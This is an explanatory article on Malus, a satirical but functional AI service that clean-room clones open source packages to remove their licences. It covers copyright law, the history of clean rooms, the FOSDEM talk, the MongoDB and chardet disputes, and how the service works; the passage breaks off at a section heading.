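# Malus, the AI tool that clones open source software

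## Open source licences, copyright in code and the clean-room method

Malus is a paid web service, part satire and part working product, that uses AI to rebuild open source software so that the original licence no longer applies. It combines a rule of copyright law, which the US Supreme Court applied to two rival bookkeeping systems in 1879, with the clean-room method, which makers of IBM-compatible computers used in the early 1980s.

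Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as Python or JavaScript. Computers often run a translation of that text, called object code, which people can barely read, so anyone who wants to repair or alter a program needs the source code. Many companies that sell software keep their source code secret, while open source authors publish theirs with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it on stated conditions.

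Almost all modern software uses packages, ready-made bundles of code that each do some job, such as reading a date. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency, and programmers list a program's dependencies in a file called a manifest (package.json in JavaScript projects). Packages have dependencies of their own, so a company that picks twenty may end up with several hundred, written by people it has never dealt with. Many programs can depend on one small package. In 2016, software around the world broke after left-pad's author deleted the package, a few lines of JavaScript that add characters to the front of text until it reaches a set length.

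### What the licences require

Suppose a company sells a payroll program and wants to include someone else's package for calculating dates. The package's licence determines what the company owes the author.

Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, the payroll company has to do little more than give credit. The text in *MIT License*, an entry in SPDX's public catalogue of standard licences, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software free of charge if they include the copyright and permission notices in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. Once the company had pasted those few lines into its documentation, it could alter the date package, keep the changes secret and charge what it liked for the result.

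Copyleft licences go further by requiring anyone who shares a changed version to release it under the same licence. The model for them is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. If the payroll company built a GPL package into its program and sold copies, it would have to put the whole program under the GPL and make the source code available to its buyers. Any buyer could then give the program away, so a company that depends on selling software will usually look for another package.

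The LGPL, or Lesser GPL, is a milder version that suits packages used inside other programs. Under it, the payroll company could keep its own code closed. When it sold copies, it would still have to make the source of the date package, including any changes it had made, available under the LGPL. It would also have to leave customers able to swap in a changed version of the package.

Both licences leave a gap, because their main duties begin only when somebody passes on a copy. A company that runs its payroll program on its own servers and lets customers log in through a browser passes on no copy. The AGPL exists to close that gap. The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) explains that the ordinary GPL allows a company to run a modified program on a public server "without ever releasing its source code to the public". *Do I need to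 provide access to source code under the AGPLv3*, an explainer on Opensource.com, identifies section 13 as the one material difference between the AGPL and the ordinary GPL. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a guide for newcomers, quotes the section's main requirement, that anyone who modifies the program must offer the modified source, at no charge, to all users who interact with it over a network.

If the payroll company built an AGPL date package into its web service, it would probably have to offer the source code of the whole service to every customer who logged in, because the licence covers all of any work based on the package. But Section 13, which imposes this duty, does not apply to a company that runs the AGPL program unmodified, and the licence does not cover a separate, independent program just because it is stored on the same disk.

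### Why the licences depend on copyright

An open source licence is a permission, and people need it only for acts that copyright reserves to the code's owner. Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, the federal copyright statute, gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, distribute copies to the public and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on the original.

Copyleft rests on those rights. The Free Software Foundation describes a developer as first asserting copyright in the software and then offering the licence. Under section 9 of the AGPL, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run the program. But nothing else gives permission to change the program or pass it on, and those acts "infringe copyright if you do not accept this License". The payroll company is therefore free to reject the terms, but it would then be like someone who owns a novel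 and may read it but may not print and sell copies.

The AGPL defines "modify" as copying from or adapting a work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", and it ties its definition of distribution to copyright law in much the same way. Its conditions therefore apply only to uses that require copyright permission. If the payroll company could get a date package that did everything the original does but contained nothing that copyright protects in the original, it would not need anyone's permission. It would not have to provide a notice or source code, and it could choose its own licence.

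A 1976 House of Representatives report, which the U.S. Code prints beside section 106, gives guidance on how different such a package would have to be. A derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original, so a detailed commentary on a book or a piece of music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe. Rewording alone is not enough, because even "wide departures or variations" infringe if they take the author's expression rather than just the ideas.

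### Baker v. Selden

The leading American case on that distinction, *Baker v. Selden*, concerned a bookkeeping system. Charles Selden was chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County, Ohio, and from 1859 he published several books on a system of his own. Bracha (2008) explains in *Commentary on Baker v. Selden (1879)* that under the existing double-entry method, a clerk recorded each transaction twice, first in the journal for a particular account and then in a general ledger. Selden's forms needed a single entry and showed the business of a day, a week or a month on one page or two facing pages. His book consisted of an essay on the system, followed by blank forms with ruled columns and headings that showed how to use it. He also applied for a patent but never got one.

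Samuelson (2004) pieced together the rest from the court record in *A Turning Point in Copyright*. On 21 August 1865 a salesman, Eleazer Baldwin, explained the system at length to W.C.M. Baker, the auditor of Greene County. Baker at first recommended buying it, and Baldwin left him a copy of the book. A month later the county declined because the price was too high. In March 1867 Baker published his own bookkeeping book. He arranged the columns differently, gave them different headings and charged less than Selden. By the autumn of 1871 he had signed up more than forty Ohio counties. Selden had died that July, deep in debt. His widow, Elizabeth, sued in 1872.

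Baldwin's testimony badly hurt Baker's case because it allowed Mrs Selden's lawyers to argue that Baker had possessed the book and had rearranged the columns to disguise his copying. Baker's lawyer, who was young and inexperienced, never had him testify about where his system came from. In January 1875 the trial court found for Mrs Selden and barred Baker from selling his book.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. In the opinion, which the UN intellectual property agency WIPO reproduces, Justice Joseph Bradley was willing to concede that Baker's account books used substantially the same system as Selden's. But he thought copyright in a book plainly could not give its author an exclusive right to the system the book explained. He gave the example of a physician who publishes a book about a new remedy. The physician can stop others from printing the book, but needs a patent to stop them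 from making the remedy, and the Patent Office will first examine whether the remedy is new. Bradley wrote that granting the same monopoly through copyright, without any examination, would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

The forms posed a difficulty because they were in the book and nobody could use the system without ruling much the same lines. Bradley held that when people cannot practise an art without the diagrams that illustrate it, or similar ones, the public may use those diagrams to practise it. A rival who reprinted them in another textbook on the subject would still infringe. Mrs Selden lost because Bradley concluded that blank account books were not a subject of copyright.

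Bracha, following Samuelson, considers it inaccurate to describe the case as the origin of the rule that copyright protects expression and not ideas, as lawyers sometimes do. Versions of that rule had existed in English and American law since the eighteenth century. Bradley drew a narrower distinction between expression and functional methods and systems, which only a patent could protect. His distinction is arguably more useful for software than the general rule, because a program is almost entirely functional.

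Congress put the rule into statute in 1976. Section 102(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2001), denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form it takes in the work. Some people feared that copyright in a program would extend to the methods inside it, and the committee behind the bill replied that the law protected the programmer's expression but not the processes. The rule is still in force. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, cites the Supreme Court's 2021 restatement of it, and international trade agreements have extended the same principle to most other countries.

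Roughly speaking, copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does. Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* gives the example of a function that checks whether a user has typed something valid. Someone can own the particular code that performs the check, but not the idea of checking. Copyright law developed around books, and this distinction fits software awkwardly. People buy a novel for its words, but they buy a payroll program for correct payslips, and most of them never see its code. Copyright therefore leaves most of what they value unprotected.

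### The clean room

Copying a program's function without copying its expression is difficult. A programmer who has read the original code may reproduce parts of it without noticing, and even one who reproduces nothing may struggle to convince a court of that. The clean-room method addresses both problems by dividing the work between people who have seen the code and people who have not.

The standard example is the IBM Personal Computer, which went on sale in August 1981. IBM built it mostly from parts any manufacturer could buy. The main obstacle for a rival was the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that starts the computer and connects its hardware to its other software. Programs written for the IBM machine relied on the BIOS, so a compatible computer needed one that behaved the same way. IBM had published the code in a technical manual but had not given anyone permission to copy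 it.

404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* outlines how Columbia Data Products, a small Maryland company, got round this. One team examined IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what a compatible BIOS had to do, such as which requests it had to accept from other programs and how it had to respond. The specification contained none of IBM's code. A second team, whose members had never seen that code, wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone. In a typical clean room, a lawyer checks the specification for protected material before the second team uses it. If the new program doesn't work properly in testing, the first team can correct or extend the specification, but it cannot show the second team how the original solved the problem.

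Accounts differ on who did this first. 404 Media credits Columbia, while Plagiarism Today names Phoenix Technologies as the producer of the first compatible BIOS. The release dates support 404 Media's account. Columbia released its MPC 1600, the first commercial computer fully compatible with IBM's, in June 1982. Compaq followed with the Compaq Portable, which went on sale in March 1983 with a clean-room BIOS that Compaq had written for its own use. Phoenix, which did not make computers, released its BIOS in 1984 and licensed it to companies that did. Manufacturers could then enter the market without running their own clean rooms, which may be why the method is so often linked with Phoenix.

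Reimplementing IBM's BIOS took months. Columbia launched its computer about ten months after IBM's, and had to produce the entire machine in that time. At Phoenix, the engineer who studied the BIOS and the colleague who wrote the replacement went back and forth for months, and by later accounts they sometimes blurred the line between what they could and could not share.

This labour was partly meant to produce evidence. Copyright forbids copying, so two programmers who independently write the same lines have not infringed each other's rights. Courts rarely have a witness to the copying itself, so an owner will try to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are alike, as Mrs Selden's lawyers did with Baldwin's testimony. A compatible BIOS was bound to resemble IBM's in some respects, since it had to do the same things. The clone makers therefore set out to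 show that the people who wrote the new code had never had access to the old, so that any resemblance had to come from the shared function, which anyone was free to use, or from chance.

Columbia and Compaq took these precautions before August 1983, when a US appeals court first decided, in a case between Apple and Franklin Computer, that copyright covered a BIOS. The law did not strictly require a clean room. Baker had kept Selden's book in his office and still won, because Selden could not own what Baker took. A clean room made that kind of defence much easier to prove. It did not help against a patent, which covers the invention itself, so someone who arrives at the invention independently can still infringe.

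## Where Malus came from and what its makers wanted to show

Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan presented Malus on 31 January 2026 at FOSDEM, an annual conference of open source developers in Brussels. Ayrey works in computer security. He wrote TruffleHog, an open source program that searches code for passwords and access keys programmers left there by mistake, and later founded the company Truffle Security around it. He told the audience he had spoken at plenty of security conferences but had never been to an open source one.

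Nolan had been coming to FOSDEM for about ten years. He is a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, where he builds software for developing countries' nature and climate programmes. According to his FOSDEM speaker biography, *Mike Nolan* (2026), he is also a social scientist who studies the political economy of technology, and his recent papers cover how layoffs affect open source communities. He has worked for Amazon, GIPHY and UNICEF, and was associate director of Open@RIT, the open source office of the Rochester Institute of Technology. He later said he made Malus a working tool because his research had been poorly received.

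### MongoDB and the TruffleHog rules

The idea for Ayrey and Nolan's talk, *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, came from Ayrey, who had a grievance. In the abstract, they trace their interest to an episode in 2025. By their account, the database company MongoDB used the AI coding tool Cursor to rebuild thousands of lines from a copyleft project, then released the result under Apache 2.0. MongoDB left the prompts, the written instructions to the AI, in the repository.

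On stage they identified the copyleft project as Ayrey's own TruffleHog, which carries the AGPL, and said MongoDB had taken 700 detection rules. A detection rule describes what one kind of secret looks like, so the scanner can recognise it among millions of lines of code. The change of licence mattered because Apache 2.0, unlike the AGPL, would let a company put those rules into a closed product. Ayrey added that MongoDB had done the work so messily that it copied some of the original code, and referred to a real email exchange about it.

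If Ayrey is right, this was not a clean room, because the AI had access to the original. That would not settle whether MongoDB infringed. Many of Amazon's access keys begin with the letters AKIA, so anyone who writes a pattern to find them has to include those letters. Two programmers working separately would write much the same pattern, just as anyone using Selden's bookkeeping system had to draw much the same lines. Programmers have more choice in how they write the code around the patterns, so copying there would be harder to defend.

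MongoDB gives a different account, though it does not answer the accusation. The abstract does not name the MongoDB program, but the description fits Kingfisher, a scanner that the company released in June 2025. In MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025), the scanner's developer says he started it in July 2024 because existing scanners were slow and raised too many false alarms. He built it on a modified copy of Nosey Parker, a scanner already under the Apache licence. The announcement advertises more than 700 "custom-built" rules and mentions TruffleHog only as a slower rival in a chart of running times.

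The credit added in later releases of Kingfisher went to Nosey Parker. MongoDB's *Changelog* records that version 1.17.0 gave that project "proper attribution" and that version 1.18.0 added a NOTICE file, where Apache-licensed projects usually put such credits. In August 2026 MongoDB replaced all of Kingfisher's built-in rules. According to its release notes, *Kingfisher v2.0.0*, most of the new rules come from a shared catalogue called Betterleaks, and the change was meant to give the community a common format and a common place to develop rules.

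MongoDB does not appear to have replied to Ayrey in public. The account of how it made the rules therefore depends on Ayrey, whose own program competes with Kingfisher, although prompts left in a public repository would be unusually direct evidence.

### The talk and its demonstrations

The talk had a fifty-minute slot in FOSDEM's Legal & Policy track. The speakers estimated that they spent thirty minutes of it on the history of copyright, moving between centuries and using a pirated edition of Victor Hugo as a prop. They argued that copyright law dates from a time when restating somebody else's work took a lot of labour, and that AI has removed that labour but the law hasn't changed.

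Ayrey began with the British statute of 1710, usually regarded as the first copyright law. He said Parliament wanted an economic tool to break up the publishers' monopolies, whereas the French later in the century treated copyright as a moral right that authors earned by writing. He asked the audience which way they thought about open source. Someone who takes the economic view will ask whether people keep writing open source code once companies can clone it, while someone who takes the moral view may think that cloning wrongs the maintainer who looks after a package, even if people write as much code as before.

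He then turned to *Baker v. Selden*. Baker had to study Selden's system, put it into his own words and have every page set in type, which Ayrey guessed took a year or more. Ayrey and Nolan used an AI tool to reword Selden's book, then put the result on sale on Amazon. The whole process took about ten minutes, most of which they spent arguing about the cover.

The next demonstration was Spacewar, an early computer game from MIT. Ayrey said recreating it as a web page had taken about three seconds, and he showed himself playing the result, which he called almost pixel accurate. The Apple II's built-in software was much harder to recreate. Franklin Computer, which had copied that software and lost to Apple in court, spent almost four years on a clean-room replacement, by Ayrey's account, and ran out of money before it could sell it. Ayrey and Nolan made their version in about an hour. It ran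 on an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer, and accepted commands. Ayrey admitted he was surprised it worked at all.

These times are informal, and the comparison favors the AI. Franklin needed a computer that customers would buy and that could withstand another lawsuit from Apple, while the demonstration only had to run on a screen in Brussels. Ayrey and Nolan also did not explain how they had checked the results for copied material. All three originals are famous, so the model's training data probably included them or descriptions of them. But even if the Apple II really took a week instead of an hour, that would still be a tiny fraction of the time Franklin spent.

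The speakers had also tracked down the Phoenix engineer who studied IBM's BIOS in the 1980s, whom they called Dave. They showed him their clones and asked what he thought of copying. He disliked the idea that others could copy a product and make the original investment worthless. When they pointed out that he had done something similar to IBM, he replied that his team had at least put work into it, though not as much as IBM had.

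Nolan and Ayrey treated this as the heart of the matter. They told the audience that Baker had made the same argument and that the courts had ruled for him because of it. But Justice Bradley's opinion rests on what copyright can cover, not on Baker's effort. On that reasoning, a book that took ten minutes would be as lawful as one that took a year. (The history was loose elsewhere as well: Ayrey moved Selden from Ohio to Rochester, New York, and dated Spacewar to the 1970s, about a decade late.)

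A weaker form of the argument still holds after the correction, which is that judges and legislators might have drawn the line between ideas and expression elsewhere if they had expected rewording to take almost no effort. Ayrey made this point by asking the audience whether the Supreme Court would have decided the case the same way if Baker had needed only ten minutes.

### The staged quarrel

The two men had told the story together up to this point, but they then began a scripted disagreement. Ayrey asked whether cloning would be ethical even if the courts allowed it. 404 Media quotes Nolan's reply that the question they should be asking was "can we get rich off of this?"

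Nolan played a salesman for the rest of the talk. He described an engineer called away from Christmas dinner because of Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does. An attacker could take over a system by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. He then turned to maintainers who had sabotaged their own packages. The author of node-ipc added code that wiped files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses, in protest at the invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the author of colors and faker put endless loops into both, in protest at large companies that used his work and paid him nothing. Nolan asked why anyone would run a stranger's code when nobody would take candy from a stranger. After each story he announced that he had clean-roomed the package and the problem was gone.

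He also listed legal costs. Many companies ban AGPL code, and some pay millions of dollars for software that checks the licences and flaws of their dependencies. His remedy was malus.sh, where a company could upload its package.json file, pay a fee and receive a fresh copy of every package listed in it.

Ayrey acted astonished. He said he thought they had built only a proof of concept, but now Nolan had connected it to Stripe, which processes card payments. He reminded Nolan that Nolan had left Amazon ten years earlier to do poorly paid work for open source and humanitarian groups. Nolan answered that open source had lost, that he was tired of being on the losing side, and that he might as well make some money while AI destroyed open source. He said he had picked FOSDEM because this track attracted his future customers' lawyers.

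The quarrel ended without a winner. PC Gamer reported that Nolan asked Ayrey, "How are you going to stop me?" Ayrey had no answer. An AI-generated video followed about a turkey that trusts humans more with every meal, until it is slaughtered just before Thanksgiving. PC Gamer's writer said he assumed the slaughter stood for the day when AI clones all open source software.

The format let Ayrey and Nolan make a full commercial case for cloning without endorsing it. It also made Nolan harder to distinguish from his character, who complained about unpaid maintainers and anxious corporations in much the same terms Nolan uses as a researcher.

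### From a conference room to the headlines

Ayrey and Nolan made Malus as a satire in response to MongoDB. The site was open, with payment working, on 31 January, about a month before the release of chardet 7.0.0. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, had used Claude to rewrite it and had then changed its licence. The rewrite made Ayrey and Nolan's warning topical by giving programmers a real, widely used package to argue about. Most people who know of Malus heard about it in March or later, when that argument had already begun.

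The site spread slowly at first. In early March, Besse's post *Clean Room as a Service* shared it with an open source forum on Lemmy, a discussion network, along with a link to the FOSDEM talk. One reader could not tell whether it was satire, "because every real AI Bro startup reads like satire". On 12 March it reached a much larger audience through Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The same day, Willison (2026) linked to it in *MALUS*, a post on his technology blog, calling it "brutal satire" and admitting he had needed a moment to confirm it was a joke.

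In the Hacker News discussion of the point about labour, one commenter compared copyright with a speed limit. A limit that police officers enforce now and then is a very different policy from one that a machine enforces against every driver who exceeds it at all, even if the wording is identical. The commenter thought that laws often rely on the labour an activity takes, without anyone having decided that they should, and that a case about AI clones might force a court to face the problem. This version of the talk's argument is better than the one about Baker because it does not depend on what the judges in 1879 had in mind.

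PC Gamer brought the story to people outside software in late March. Its writer found the talk through The PrimeTime, a programming channel on YouTube, and based his article on the talk itself, without mentioning chardet. He thought clean rooms had seemed reasonable partly because of the effort they took, and that this defence didn't apply to a couple of AI bots.

On 31 March Malus entered the OECD's incident monitor, a database of harms caused by AI. The entry, *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns*, says that the tool violates intellectual property rights and therefore classes it as an "incident", meaning a harm that has already happened. Software wrote the summary and the classification from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view. The entry does not mention the satire, and it treats the violation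 as settled although no court had ruled on whether Malus infringes those rights.

404 Media published the fullest report on 21 April, and Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* (2026) summarised it a day later. 404 Media cited the rewrite of chardet as a real example of what Malus satirised, and asked Dan Blanchard, who had made the rewrite, for his opinion. He had not been sure at first that Malus was satire either, because he expected somebody to build a real service like it eventually.

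### Why the satire had to work

Malus is satire, but Nolan told 404 Media that he and Ayrey thought it important for customers to receive what they paid for. He had published research on open source communities for over a decade, and he felt that developers had largely dismissed it because they thought themselves too special and too intelligent to be laid off. He expected them to dismiss pure satire in the same way. A shop that sells clones of open source packages is harder for developers to dismiss than an article predicting that companies will buy them.

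Nolan also aimed Malus partly at the open source community itself. He believes that companies exploit maintainers, who mistake the wide use of their software for a victory, and he hoped Malus would "make people think critically about their position". Reporters tended to describe the purpose more simply. PC Gamer found the project a little tongue-in-cheek and thought it was meant to highlight the problem that AI poses for open source, and 404 Media called it an elaborate satire meant to draw attention to a real problem. Both descriptions are fair, but they present AI as the main problem, while Nolan objects to an arrangement between companies and volunteers that existed long before AI could write code.

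Ayrey's reasons are less well documented, because Nolan gave the later interviews. In the abstract they wrote together, the two promised to demonstrate clean rooms on a large scale and to explore what they meant for open source and its community. They also said that AI agents could already recreate 90% of the open source supply chain "in seconds", but gave no calculation for that figure. A working service shows that someone can upload a list of packages and get code back. It doesn't show that agents can recreate 90% of open source, that the code is any good, or that the buyer may lawfully use it.

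Nolan told 404 Media that Malus belonged to a real limited liability company with a bank account and was profitable, having made "probably hundreds" of dollars so far. At the advertised price of a cent per kilobyte, each hundred dollars pays for roughly ten megabytes of packages. Nolan did not describe his customers, but sales this small look more like curious programmers trying Malus out than large companies replacing their dependencies.

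He discussed them a little more in a video interview in the spring of 2026, available as a transcript in FindTube's *This company killed open source*. He appeared in character as the chief executive of MalusCorp, "liberating" maintainers from their burdens so that they could finally take a vacation. Asked whether anyone had sent him a cease-and-desist letter, he said no, only love letters from fans, some of whom wanted to know where he lived so that they could visit him in the night. It is hard to know how far to trust the denial because he was joking, but it is consistent with the absence of any reported legal action.

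Near the end of the interview he came closer to speaking for himself. He said he could understand why people who liked open source were frustrated, and he encouraged them to see Malus less as a "singular enemy" than as a caricature of the world they were starting to live in. The interviewer told viewers that the software existed and the company had real paying clients. This is the latest account of the service in operation.

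Closing malus.sh would not stop people from using its method, because a free imitation exists. The imitation's documentation, *phalus 0.6.1*, credits Ayrey and Nolan and describes their service as "satirical-but-functional". The imitation has no user accounts and takes no payments, so anyone who already pays for access to an AI model can run it on their own computer.

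## How Malus turns a package into a clone

A Malus customer uploads a manifest, gets a quote and pays by card. A set of AI agents then writes a specification of each package, and a second set writes new code from that specification. Agents are models that work through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. The new code goes through some automatic tests, and the customer receives it under a licence called MalusCorp-0.

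### The order and the price

MalusCorp advertised the service for the package systems of eight programming languages, but an early visitor found that the site accepted only package.json, the JavaScript manifest. It rejected the visitor's Python manifest, which listed an old version of chardet, so at that point Malus could not have cloned the package that made it topical. After accepting a package.json file, the site showed a price and then a Stripe payment page.

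A package.json file lists the names and versions of dependencies but contains none of their code, so Malus has to fetch whatever its agents read. It normally lists only the packages that a program's developers chose, and leaves out the dependencies of those packages. Suppose the payroll company uploads a file with twenty entries, which together need several hundred more packages. If Malus clones only the twenty, each clone must either include its own code for what the original left to other packages or keep using those packages under their old licences. On stage, Nolan offered to replace a company's whole software bill of materials, a full inventory of the components in its programs, but he did not explain how Malus would deal with components that package.json omits.

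Malus charges a fixed rate per kilobyte of package size, with a minimum charge for small orders. In April, 404 Media reported a rate of one cent per kilobyte. The unpacked size of lodash, a popular collection of small functions for jobs such as sorting and filtering lists, is 1.41 megabytes, or about 1,410 kilobytes, according to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. If Malus charges by that figure, a clone of lodash costs about $14.10. The early visitor had estimated the rate at a dollar per megabyte, which would have made the same clone $1.41. MalusCorp may have raised its prices between March and April, or the visitor may have misjudged the rate from a single quote.

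Lodash carries the MIT licence, so the buyer's $14.10 would remove little more than the duty to include a copyright notice.

Size is a poor guide to how hard a package is to clone, though charging by it is simple. The lodash download includes a full version, a smaller core version and a third version for a different style of programming, so the customer pays for many functions more than once. A 20-kilobyte package that does difficult mathematics would cost 20 cents before the minimum charge is applied.

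Malus accepts packages of up to 10 megabytes and orders of up to 50 packages. At a cent per kilobyte, the largest package costs about $100 and the largest order about $5,000. A company replacing several hundred dependencies would need to place several orders.

### The left-pad demonstration

Ayrey and Nolan began their talk with a small example of the method, the package left-pad, whose entire code they put on a slide. Its maintainer had deliberately deleted it, and by their account it had no licence in 2016, so nobody had permission to distribute it. They asked how a company could get around both problems. The obvious solution, asking ChatGPT to remake it, would put the original code in front of the model, which might copy a line or two. They asked how anyone would know whether "the robot cheated".

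They then split the work between two chats. They pasted left-pad's code into one chat and asked for a detailed specification of how it worked that included none of the code. The specification came out longer than left-pad itself. They copied the specification into a new chat, which contained nothing else, and asked for a program that met it, which ChatGPT wrote.

A specification of left-pad might state that the program takes some text, a target length and, optionally, a character to fill the gap. It would add that the program uses a space if no character is given, and returns the text unchanged if it is already long enough. These facts cover only what left-pad does, so whoever writes the new code has to decide afresh how to do it. They might add one character at a time until the text is long enough, or measure the gap first and fill it in one step.

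The new chat took the place of the Phoenix engineer who had never seen IBM's code, but the model behind it had probably read left-pad in training. Ayrey and Nolan also did not describe any check on the specification before they pasted it into the new chat, whereas a human clean room would normally involve a lawyer at that step. This hardly matters for left-pad, which has so little code to copy. For a package of ten thousand lines, somebody would have to compare a very long specification with the code to make sure it contained nothing protected, which would bring back much of the labour that Malus is supposed to remove.

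### Documentation or source code

MalusCorp's website and the essay on its blog describe a stricter process than the one in the demonstration. According to them, the agents that write the specification read only public documentation and never see the source code. Plagiarism Today describes Malus the same way.

In the demonstration, by contrast, the chat that wrote the specification received all of left-pad's source code. The interview on FindTube also suggests that Malus's agent reads the source code. When the interviewer asked how Malus copied software legally, Nolan described Phoenix's clean room, in which the first engineer read the source code. The interviewer then told viewers that one of Malus's agents uses "the original code" to write its specification. That was her summary rather than Nolan's statement, and his answer is compatible with either account if he meant Phoenix only as a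 rough comparison. 404 Media does not say what the agent that writes the specifications receives.

If the agents read only documentation, the separation is stricter than the one at Phoenix. An agent that has never received the source code cannot copy a distinctive passage from it into the specification, except from memory. But documentation is rarely complete. Maintainers explain the ordinary use of a package, but may not record what it does with an empty list, a misspelt date or a number too large to store. Other programs can come to rely on that undocumented behaviour, and the agents would have to guess at it. MalusCorp's ability to keep its promise to recreate "any open source project" would therefore depend on the quality of the project's documentation.

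If the agents read the source code, they can also describe undocumented behaviour, and the clone is more likely to match. But the separation then depends entirely on the specification. An agent that described a program line by line, keeping the original order and internal names, would produce something close to an English translation of the code. The coding agent could translate it back into JavaScript without seeing the original, and the result might still follow the original's structure closely. This is a practical concern because the left-pad specification is longer than the code it describes, so it has room for every detail.

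The way npm distributes packages makes it harder to assume that Malus's agents work only from documentation. A package's introductory file and its code normally arrive in the same download, so Malus would have to remove the code before an agent opened the folder. That is easy to program, but MalusCorp has not shown that Malus does it. Malus would also have to stop both sets of agents from fetching the code themselves, because an agent with an internet connection can download almost any open source package in seconds.

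If the original's maintainer sued, a Malus customer would need to know which account is right. Engineers in a human clean room can testify, but the customer would instead need records such as the instructions to each agent, the files it opened and the finished specification. Neither Nolan's interviews nor the talk mentions such records.

### Tests, delivery and the licence

404 Media reported that Malus runs performance tests on the new code and scans it for common vulnerabilities. Performance tests measure how fast a program runs or how much memory it uses. To check that the clone gives the same answers as the original, Malus would also have to run both on the same inputs or use the original's own tests. MalusCorp has not said whether it does either, or what happens when a clone fails.

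In his sales pitch on stage, Nolan promised clones "100%" free of CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws. Almost any new program could meet that standard, because people add an entry after somebody finds and reports a flaw in a particular product, and nobody has yet examined a new clone. Scanning the clone for common mistakes is more informative than checking it for CVEs, though a scan finds only the kinds of mistake the scanner's makers thought to look for.

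The customer then receives the code under the MalusCorp-0 licence, which requires no credit and has no copyleft condition. The website also promises that the customer will "own outright" whatever Malus delivers. These promises are hard to reconcile, because the owner of a program's copyright does not need a licence to use it. Plagiarism Today calls the promise of ownership "completely untrue", since American law gives no copyright to code that an AI generated. On that view, the customer and anyone else who obtains the clone may use it freely.

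### The jokes and the missing information

Malus really does accept uploads, quote a price, take payment and deliver code, but much of the text on its site is a joke. In one of the invented testimonials, Chad Stockholder, engineering director of Profit First LLC, says he used to feel guilty about maintainers until he remembered that guilt does not appear in quarterly reports. The site also offers an offshore indemnity, which would normally be a promise to cover customers' losses if a maintainer sued them, but the terms at the bottom of the page withdraw any such protection. Under those terms, Malus provides the service "as is" and disclaims responsibility for legal consequences, moral implications and "late-night guilt spirals".

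The last phrase is comic, but a customer would be unwise to treat the rest of the disclaimer as a joke, because software companies put very similar wording in their real terms. The MIT licence also provides software without a warranty. The indemnity, which a buyer might want to rely on, is the most obviously satirical part of the site.

The footer advertises "Emergency AGPL Removal", which could be a joke about frightened corporate lawyers or another name for the ordinary service. A link labelled "Our Robots" did not work when Plagiarism Today tried it. That page would have been the natural place to explain which AI models Malus uses, and MalusCorp has not disclosed them anywhere else.

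The most important thing outsiders don't know about Malus is which models it uses. Without knowing this, a customer cannot judge the quality of the code or tell whether the same model writes both the specification and the program. MalusCorp claims that its coding agents never trained on the original source code. Plagiarism Today was sceptical, because it would be very difficult to train a programming model without showing it open source software. MalusCorp has a few hundred dollars of revenue, so it almost certainly rents its models from one of the large AI companies. It would then have no control over what the models were trained on and probably no way to find out.

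### What a paying customer received

The PrimeTime, the YouTube channel that led PC Gamer to the talk, gives the only detailed public account of an order. In *This can't be real*, the presenter says he thought the site was satire and bought something to make sure. He checked the price of a larger project, possibly React, but chose two tiny packages, left-pad and is-number, and paid 50 cents for both. That is the smallest US dollar card payment Stripe normally allows, so he probably paid the minimum.

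He examined the clone of is-number on screen. The package checks whether a value is an ordinary number, or text that represents one. He first ran the original package's tests, and all 111 passed. He then replaced the original code with the code from Malus and ran the tests again, and all 111 passed.

He also compared the two programs and found them "vastly different". To rule out values that are not ordinary numbers, the original subtracts the value from itself and checks that the result is zero. This works because subtracting infinity or the special value NaN ("not a number") from itself does not give zero in JavaScript. The clone uses a separate function, which among other checks compares the value with itself. NaN fails that comparison because it is the only JavaScript value that does not equal itself. The clone also rechecks something it has already established, which the presenter thought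 was typical of AI-generated code.

This is good evidence that Malus delivered a working clone of one package, and it suggests that the coding agent did not simply reproduce that package from memory. But is-number is only a few lines long, and 111 tests cover most of what it can do. A larger package can go wrong in many more ways and usually has far fewer tests per line. The presenter compared the code by eye and did not show a test of the left-pad clone. The order also does not show what the specification agents read, because is-number is simple enough for its documentation to describe it almost completely.

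The presenter concluded that Malus appeared to be a legitimate company. When viewers suggested that it could be both a business and a satire, he objected that nobody can take people's money and then call the sale a joke, though one viewer pointed out that comedians get paid for jokes.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Malus. Nolan told 404 Media "It works", but gave no results for particular packages. To test it properly, someone would need to order clones of packages of different sizes, run each original's tests on its clone, try inputs those tests don't cover and use software to look for copied passages. At a cent per kilobyte, clones of fifty packages averaging 100 kilobytes each would cost only $50.

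## The chardet rewrite and how it differs from Malus

Chardet, the package that made Malus topical, is a Python library that works out which encoding a text uses. Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is a table that matches those numbers to characters. The number 233 stands for é in the encoding that Windows used in Western Europe and for й in the one it used in Russia. Many old files and web pages don't state their encoding, and a program that picks the wrong one displays gibberish. Chardet looks for patterns in the numbers, such as pairs of letters that are common in one language, and returns the most likely encoding.

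Mark Pilgrim, who has written several books about Python, released chardet 1.0 in December 2006. He had translated it from Mozilla's C++ detector, and it inherited the LGPL license from Mozilla's code. In 2011 he deleted his online accounts and disappeared from the public internet. Other volunteers kept chardet going, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it in his spare time for more than twelve years. Blanchard writes in *chardet rewrite controversy* that people and automated systems download it more than 130 million times a month.

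### Why Blanchard wanted a new licence

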